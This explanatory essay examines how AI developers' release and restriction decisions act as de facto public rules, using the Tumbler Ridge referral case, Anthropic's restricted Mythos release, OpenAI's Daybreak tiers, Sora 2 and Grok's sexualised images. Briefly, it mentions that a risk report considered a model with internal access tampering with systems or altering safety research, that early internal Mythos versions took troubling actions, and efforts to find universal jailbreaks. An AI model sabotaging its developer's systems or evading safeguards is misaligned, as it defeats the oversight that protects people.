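# How companies' decisions about releasing and restricting AI act as policy when governments have not set clear rules

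## When a company's decision works as a public rule

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what to release, who may use it and for what. Where governments have set no clear rule, those decisions can govern people who never dealt with the company. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, closed the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence, and some of its employees urged it to tell the police. OpenAI did not, because it judged that the messages did not meet its own standard of "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

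OpenAI later described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policy (its written list of forbidden uses) and whether to refer the case to the police. Canadian law gave the reviewers no rule for deciding on a referral. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals must report patients who seem to pose a serious threat, but AI companies have no comparable duty.

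A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and controls its first release, while a deployer uses someone else's model in a product, service or operation. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make the same distinction in *Mapping AI Policy*, where the two are adjacent links in a chain from chip makers to end users. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the chatbot, so there was no separate deployer between the developer and the user in the Canadian case.

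A deployment decision is a choice to release, withhold, limit or withdraw an AI system, or to permit or forbid a use of it. Closing one account is a small example. A much larger one is the set of limits on military use that brought Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, into dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. OpenAI's standard for calling the police is also a deployment decision, since it set what would happen when someone used the system in a forbidden way. A de facto rule is a constraint or permission that governs what people do in practice, although no law establishes it. A policy gap is a question on which public authorities have given no direction, conflicting direction, or direction that the people affected cannot read.

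### A three-part test

A company's decision works as a public rule only when all three of these conditions hold: it affects people outside the contract, those people have no practical alternative, and no public authority has decided the matter. Most product decisions do not work this way. A company that raises a price or drops a feature, for example, changes its deal with its customers, who can complain or leave.

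OpenAI's reporting standard works as a public rule. The pupils and teachers at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School had not agreed to it and could not have chosen a stricter one. A parent can pick a different chatbot for her own child but has no say over which one a stranger uses. The police had no reason to ask for messages they did not know existed, and Parliament had not required companies to report them.

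That last point is open to challenge. The Canadian justice minister's office said that criminal law is "technology-neutral" and applies to technology companies as it does to any other, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The province, along with survivors and witnesses, is suing OpenAI for negligence, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If a court finds that the company owed the town a duty of care, that duty already existed in June 2025, though nobody could have looked it up at the time. It seems fairer to base the test on the guidance available to the company on the day it decided, and there was very little.

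OpenAI's next steps looked even more like a public rule. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 the company promised the minister a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat violators. The killer had kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. OpenAI had also revised its criteria for police referral with help from mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the same messages would be referred under the new criteria. Ministers had pressed for changes, and the justice minister had threatened legislation. Parliament passed nothing, but OpenAI still lowered the threshold for reporting private conversations to the police, for every ChatGPT user in Canada. The lower threshold may catch the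 next attacker, but it will probably also send the police more people who meant nothing by what they typed. For banks and doctors, legislators strike that balance.

A similar decision fails the test in China. Since 15 July 2026, companies there that offer AI companions, meaning services that simulate a personality for ongoing emotional interaction, have had to intervene when they detect a threat to a user's life and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains each article of the measures, which five government bodies issued. A company that calls a user's mother may be reaching someone who is outside the contract and had no choice, so the first two conditions can still hold. The third does not, because the state already requires the call.

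The Chinese duty is still narrow. It excludes question-answering services and work assistants, and it requires contacting the family rather than the police. If a general-purpose chatbot in China came across a user planning to shoot other people, these measures would leave its operator with the same question OpenAI faced. Whether a policy gap exists therefore depends on the exact question as much as on the country.

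### Kinds of policy gap

Public authorities can leave a matter open without being silent on it. At least five situations have this effect:

- The law is silent, as Canada's was on whether an AI company must report a dangerous user.
- Authorities conflict. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, and a privacy group replied that the agency has no such power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.
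- A standard exists but is vague. Colorado's original act of 2024 told developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which left much of the detail to the firms.
- Direction exists but those affected cannot read it. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).
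- A law applies but nobody can yet enforce it. Providers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine them only a year later, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

Vague laws and unenforced laws are borderline cases because the government has given some direction, but they count here because they still leave decisions to the company. Where the law is silent, a company can write the rule itself. When authorities conflict, it can choose which to obey, and a cautious company may follow the stricter one everywhere. When a standard is vague, the company decides what it means in practice, and a regulator may later adopt that definition if it has no other. Under a law without penalties, a company decides how soon to comply. Unlike the other cases, a threshold that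 a developer cannot interpret reduces its freedom, because it has to guess and may hold back a model that the government would have allowed.

AI companies in the United States made several commitments to the government during 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has made clear which agency judges whether companies have kept them, or at what point a company has failed. The institute worries about officials more than firms, since an agency with no published criteria can punish a company without having to state its reasons. Because the commitments are vague, companies also have to work out for themselves what they promised.

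### Binding AI law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states were still moving ahead without one on 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Congress has acted on particular harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for instance, requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes once someone notifies them. States have done far more. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Their requirements vary widely. Texas requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, and it prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Some states require the largest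 developers to publish safety frameworks. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 with a lighter one built on notices to consumers. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative blueprint and the FTC's proposed statement. None of these is a statute, though a White House letter was enough to stop a bill in Utah, according to Snow (2026) in *Nobody is governing AI*. One of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, is rewriting it so that it would displace only the weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

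The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, but has postponed some of its main parts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since this month, AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. But the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing will not apply until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys will not apply until August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI law, and the AI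 bill that an earlier Labour government promised has not appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. China has no single AI statute in force either, but it has issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, content labels and now AI companions. Generative services that could sway public opinion must file or register with the authorities, and 748 had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

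General laws on negligence, fraud and consumer protection apply to AI companies in all these places, but the gap in rules written specifically for AI is widest in Britain and at the federal level in the United States. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in late November that elected governments must shape the future of AI, but he then only asked companies to be transparent and responsible, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. About a month earlier, his AI minister had promised stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said these included "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In Europe, the gap is narrower for model developers than for employers and lenders who deploy high-risk systems, at least until the end of 2027.

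For services offered to the public, companies have the least room to set their own rules in China, where regulators also enforce theirs. By June 2025, large websites and AI platforms directed by Shanghai's internet regulator had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents for violations, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language review, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Fines under the companion measures are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small by European standards. But the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, and that threat presumably matters more to companies.

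### Delegated and assumed authority

Political scientists use the term "private governance" for rule-making by bodies outside the state, a practice much older than AI. In *Rethinking Private Authority*, Green (2014) found two forms of it in environmental politics. In the first, states delegate a task to a private body, which acts on their behalf. In the second, which Green calls entrepreneurial, private actors write their own rules and get others to adopt them through persuasion, pressure or some material benefit.

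Writing in The Regulatory Review, Green gives an example of delegated authority and one of assumed authority, both from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed fairly quickly to create a market in carbon offsets and delegated the monitoring of projects to private firms, supervised by a United Nations secretariat. The large emitters could not agree on emissions trading more broadly. Two non-governmental organisations introduced the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for companies to count their emissions, which became the standard. From such cases, Green generally expects governments to delegate when powerful states agree and a strong institution can supervise, and private groups to assume authority when states are divided or the institution is weak.

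Both forms occur in AI. China's companion measures require app stores to check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it, so the stores police the market on the state's behalf. The European Union leaves much of the technical detail of its high-risk rules to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Delegation can create its own policy gap when the delegate does not complete its task, and the late arrival of those standards is one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

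OpenAI's reporting threshold is assumed authority, but it fits Green's account imperfectly. In both forms of authority Green describes, the private rule-maker secures the consent of those who adopt its rules. Companies that count their emissions by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, for example, have chosen to do so. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge adopted OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI did not need to persuade them, because it ran the system and could apply its own standard. Green's example of Walmart is closer, since suppliers must meet its sustainability standards or lose its business, but even they know what the standard is and can in principle sell elsewhere. Green also cautions against the idea that private rules arise only where states have declined to govern. That caution applies to Canada, where ministers' threats helped to change the threshold even though no minister wrote it.

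Bill C-34, the digital safety bill that the Canadian government introduced in 2026, would shift the arrangement partly towards delegation. Parliament had not passed it as of late September, when CityNews described it. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes having crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The companies would presumably still draft those protocols and decide what counts as a crisis, but they would do so under a statute. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, expects that to make cases like Tumbler Ridge easier to argue in court.

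## Deciding who gets access to a powerful model

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police applied to people who already had ChatGPT. A developer first has to decide who may use a model at all. If it judges a new model too dangerous to sell to everyone, it can make a restricted release, giving the model only to selected users, often as a first stage before wider access. The developer tests the model, chooses the first users, sets conditions for them and later decides whether to let in more.

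The best-known early example is GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. By August two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size, so the last months of OpenAI's delay did little to limit access.

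### Testing the model and judging the risk

Seven years later Anthropic faced the same choice with more at stake. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

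Anthropic's staff ran many of the tests, and outside groups, including government organisations, ran others. In the system card for Mythos, the document of test results that accompanies a new model, Anthropic admitted that its evidence on catastrophic risk in general was becoming less firm. Mythos scored near the maximum on many of the objective tests, so the company relied more on trends in performance and on employees' impressions, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

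Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a published account of which capabilities would trigger which protections. A Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. Catastrophic risk remained low by the framework's measures, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic held the model back because of what it could do to other people's software, and the framework did not require any restriction for that reason. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold against which to check the decision, and nobody had a right to contest it.

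Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers through Project Glasswing. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the decision in a post on launch day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie were more doubtful about the evidence. Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship, but the company had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms. A security firm, Aisle, had also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

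### The first fifty organisations

Anthropic named eleven launch partners for the programme, Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that it did not name, on the stated criterion that they build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement described no general way to apply, and so no way to challenge a refusal. Four of the named partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had also invested in Anthropic or announced that they would. This does not make them bad choices, since much of the world's software runs on their systems, but a public body awarding the places would have to declare such connections.

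Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to give the largest vendors access first, so that they could patch the software most people use before attackers got a similar model. They worried about other software, because language models work best on material like their training data, which includes plenty of browser code but very little firmware from medical devices or industrial control systems. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the missing expertise and use the model for the rest of the work. Fifty companies cannot check all of that software, so Schneier and Lie wanted academic researchers and specialists to have access too.

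The partners agreed to use Mythos only for defensive security work and to share what they learned with one another as far as they were able. Anthropic's usage policy still applied to them. Anthropic paid for much of the early use with up to $100 million in credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that the slow part of the work was now checking, disclosing and patching them. In Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Claude Mythos flagged 6,202 serious flaws, and reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as real, 1,094 of them serious, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an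 industry body, counted 1,596 findings that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source maintainers by 22 May and 97 confirmed patches. In September the security firm VulnCheck put the total at 26,153 findings and 202 fixes.

Those figures may understate the benefit, because a company that fixes its own product does not have to tell Anthropic. Still, the case for a restricted release depends on defenders using their head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release the details that might explain why.

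### Widening access

In late April, Anthropic wanted to raise the number of companies with access to about 120, but the White House opposed the expansion, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials were concerned about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. It also lists the National Security Agency among the model's users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither side cited a law requiring the government's consent, but the White House's informal objection was the closest thing to outside review that the selection of companies had yet received.

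On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the increase that the White House had resisted. This time the company explained its reasons more fully. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had sought out industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so a hospital could not find out from the company whether its patient-record supplier had access, and a supplier that had been passed over could not compare itself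 with those chosen.

A week later Anthropic released a successor to everyone by dividing one model into two products, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards, which are technical measures that limit its use. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend both.

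The timing of the release is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had just written. In April the company had made general release depend on new safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough. On 9 June it declared Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for release. It gave substantial test results. Outsiders offered a reward for breaking the classifiers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief first look. Perhaps the final results arrived that week, but Anthropic had never said what result would be good enough, so nobody else could tell whether Fable 5 had met the standard or Anthropic had changed it.

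Since then the company has replaced much of its private selection with an application process. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which took effect on 6 October, set out three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
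| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

These criteria are far more specific than April's. A penetration-testing firm, for example, can qualify for the middle tier if it has recently been publicly credited with finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Applicants must also promise certain security controls, and most must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic reviews the second application too. The company keeps "sole discretion" to narrow or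 withdraw access when it sees a breach of its policies.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European institutions had to negotiate for access like any other customer. The first users of Anthropic's Mythos model were mainly American, although the UK's AI Security Institute could test it early, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have early access. In the spring Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to its own new model, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its talks, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

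Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and Anthropic then offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model. The offer began a longer negotiation. The Commission wanted a framework for secure access on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and heise online adds that the talks covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

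On 10 September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The agency already had one of OpenAI's specialised security models. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

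Some of the three-month delay came from Europe's own conditions rather than from Anthropic. OpenAI's offer also gave ENISA a practical alternative, which weakens the case for treating Anthropic's selection as a public rule for ENISA. Other organisations had less bargaining power than ENISA. It speaks for a market of 27 countries whose regulators can fine Anthropic, yet it received the model five months after the first American banks and software firms.

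### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI initially offered broader access. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to users who passed identity checks, according to CyberScoop. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. The public got the ordinary model, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive.

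The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers for approved users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models with special training in attack techniques. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red. Researchers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable would therefore gain little from access to Blue and much more from access to Red.

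Individuals and organisations can apply to both tiers. OpenAI checks their identity, restricts and monitors what they do, and requires legal attestations that their work is authorised. It concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but considers it crucial that defenders get them before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI says it has also put $1 billion into subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments and infrastructure operators.

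In the spring the two companies had different policies, which The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* described as "tightly gated" and "verified-but-broad". The difference has since shrunk, and an independent researcher can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier with a passport and a description of the work. Both companies now have tiers of access and check applicants' identities, though no regulator asked them to, and each still approves its own applicants.

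### Exclusion by country or ownership

Developers also exclude whole classes of customer, whatever each one plans to do. Anthropic had long refused to serve users in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any organisation majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever the organisation operates. It argued that such firms may have to share data with Chinese intelligence services, and could use Claude to help the Chinese military or to train competing models.

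US export law was less restrictive. At the time, it controlled the sale of advanced chips and restricted dealings with companies on government lists, but it did not generally stop an American developer from letting an unlisted firm use a model on American servers. A developer could lawfully serve a games studio in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner, though Anthropic's rule excluded such a customer. Later that month, the Commerce Department adopted its own ownership test, which applied only to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the test for a year in November 2025.

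The ownership rule is clearer than anything Anthropic published about Glasswing, since a company can check its share register to see whether it qualifies. The rule is also foreign policy. The studio's employees may have no connection to the Chinese state, but their status can change only if the studio's owner does. They can still use another developer's model, including open-weight Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The exclusion is therefore less binding than a US government ban would be, though the employees would have fewer good alternatives if other leading developers copied the rule.

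### Use inside the developer

Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This stage differs from development because the system is already in use. Employees may use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, and may connect them to the company's code and servers. A model that helps to build its successor also affects everyone who later uses that successor.

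Harm can also start inside the company. In a risk report on its Mythos model, Anthropic considered how a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research. It therefore treated internal use as a separate decision and, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before staff could use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's infrastructure. Mythos passed, but Anthropic later found problems in its own safety processes and described several troubling actions by early internal versions. Anthropic itself chose to hold the review, set its length and judged the result.

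Kwon and Casper found that the laws of 2025 left much of the decision about access to the developer. The EU's AI Act exempts research before a system reaches the market but counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service, so it is unclear when research becomes use. California's law on frontier models covers internal use but does not define how extensive that use must be. A bill in Congress defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

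A developer can sometimes decide where internal use ends and release begins. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model, and it did so on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the duty arose earlier, because some launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's announcement mentions this early use. Whether it counts as a release depends on the meaning of the policy, which Anthropic wrote and can amend.

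### Who counts as a credible defender

A natural principle for a restricted release is to give a dangerous model first to credible defenders, people who will use it to protect others. Schneier and Lie object to a company deciding by itself who those defenders are. They write that Anthropic is deciding "which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first", and that if it overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who never had a say will bear the consequences. Such a decision meets all three conditions of a public rule: a hospital's patients have no contract with Anthropic, they cannot scan the hospital's software themselves, and no public authority has decided which hospitals come first.

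Even a company that overlooks no one must decide which defenders should get access first. An American company might naturally choose the firms whose products Americans use, while someone in a smaller country might choose the national cybersecurity agency. If that country's government also spies on journalists, its agency may both protect the power grid and threaten the opposition, and a model that finds flaws for one purpose will find them for the other. The company therefore has to rank countries' claims and judge how far to trust their governments. Technical skill does not settle those questions, and voters in a democracy can remove officials who answer them badly, but not company executives.

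One defense of letting developers decide who gets access is that they cannot avoid deciding. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as the people who maintain OpenBSD. If it had kept the model from everyone, the software flaws it found would have stayed in place until somebody else found them, and Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Either choice would have put people at risk without giving them a say. Marcelo Crespo's *Claude Mythos* defends the restriction by comparing AI to aviation and nuclear power, where operators have to show that a system is safe before they use it at scale.

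The reply succeeds against critics who think Anthropic should have declined to choose, but Schneier and Lie are not among them. They regard the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness. They want independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and paid access for outside researchers, none of which would have required Anthropic to release Mythos any earlier. Crespo's comparison with airlines and reactor operators also supports their case more than his, because those companies do not certify themselves. A company may have to choose the first recipients in a hurry, but that does not explain why, months later, it should keep the list secret or be the only body that can reconsider a refusal.

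Anthropic conceded part of this when it launched Glasswing, suggesting that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the best place for such work in the medium term. The closest thing to such a body so far is the US government's role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access, which involves officials whom American voters can hold responsible, at least indirectly. But a European grid operator that applies for the same tier has to satisfy a foreign company and a foreign government.

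## How releasing without limits also sets a rule

A developer that puts no limit on a use has also made a deployment decision. Anthropic's list of partners determined whose software got checked first, and a release without such a list allows anyone to use the system that way until somebody stops them. People start using the system at once, some come to rely on it, and any harm begins before an authority has reviewed the use. Those who object then have to find the harm, work out which law covers it and persuade the company or a court to take away something users already have. If the developer had asked for approval first, it would have had to make the case for allowing the use.

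### Sora 2 and other people's characters

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing them. It set different defaults for real people and fictional characters. The model would not show recognisable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, and individuals could control who made videos of them. But the owner of a cartoon character had to tell OpenAI to stop using the character. Copyright law usually requires permission to copy a protected character, though courts had not yet settled how it applied to video generators.

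Users soon made videos of Pikachu, Mario and SpongeBob SquarePants, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator. The app required an invitation but quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store charts, according to a press report that Currier (2025) quotes. Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and legal experts predicted lawsuits, according to Cartoon Brew.

OpenAI gave way on Friday 3 October, three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for people's faces, and said they could forbid any use. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He gave no date for the new controls beyond "soon" and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

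OpenAI had to pay to build the controls, but rights holders had to press for them. Within a few days, they had to learn of the policy, look for copies of their characters and threaten OpenAI with consequences. Companies the size of Disney employ people to do this. An independent illustrator, who has no such staff, probably benefited from a fight she could not have won alone. The outcome would also affect much more than Sora, because Altman wrote that OpenAI would try out its approach there and then apply it across its products.

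Altman defended the launch by saying that the company had discussed the question at length beforehand and could now "do more than just theorize". He has a point, because nobody knew how much people would enjoy what he called interactive fan fiction, and he reported that many owners were excited about it. But OpenAI could have run the same experiment using only characters whose owners had already agreed. It did retreat quickly compared with older platforms, which also grew first and dealt with copyright later. According to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*, it took a lawsuit to make YouTube check every upload.

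### Grok and photographs of real people

The people affected in the second case had much less power than film studios. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. Users could alter other people's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

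There are two main estimates of how many were sexual. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period to be sexualised, which implies a total of roughly three million. Its definition includes people in swimwear and does not depend on consent, so the total probably includes some images that nobody objected to. The sample also held 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. With a count of 101, that estimate could be off by about a fifth either way, but even the low end would be many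 thousands of sexualised images of children in eleven days.

X at first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying customers, who could still generate images that undressed strangers. X changed its default on 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, when it restricted the feature for everyone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It also said that Grok's account on X would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

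Governments took longer, though some acted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In mid-October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It had also been unable to investigate images made in the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. British officials had no clear power to impose limits on that service, but xAI restricted it after Ofcom pressed it to, and later blocked pornographic images for British users.

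The European Commission had more existing law to use. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess any new feature that could seriously change the risks before launching it, and in January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The investigation was still open this month. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it had. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also thought at first that existing law was enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*.

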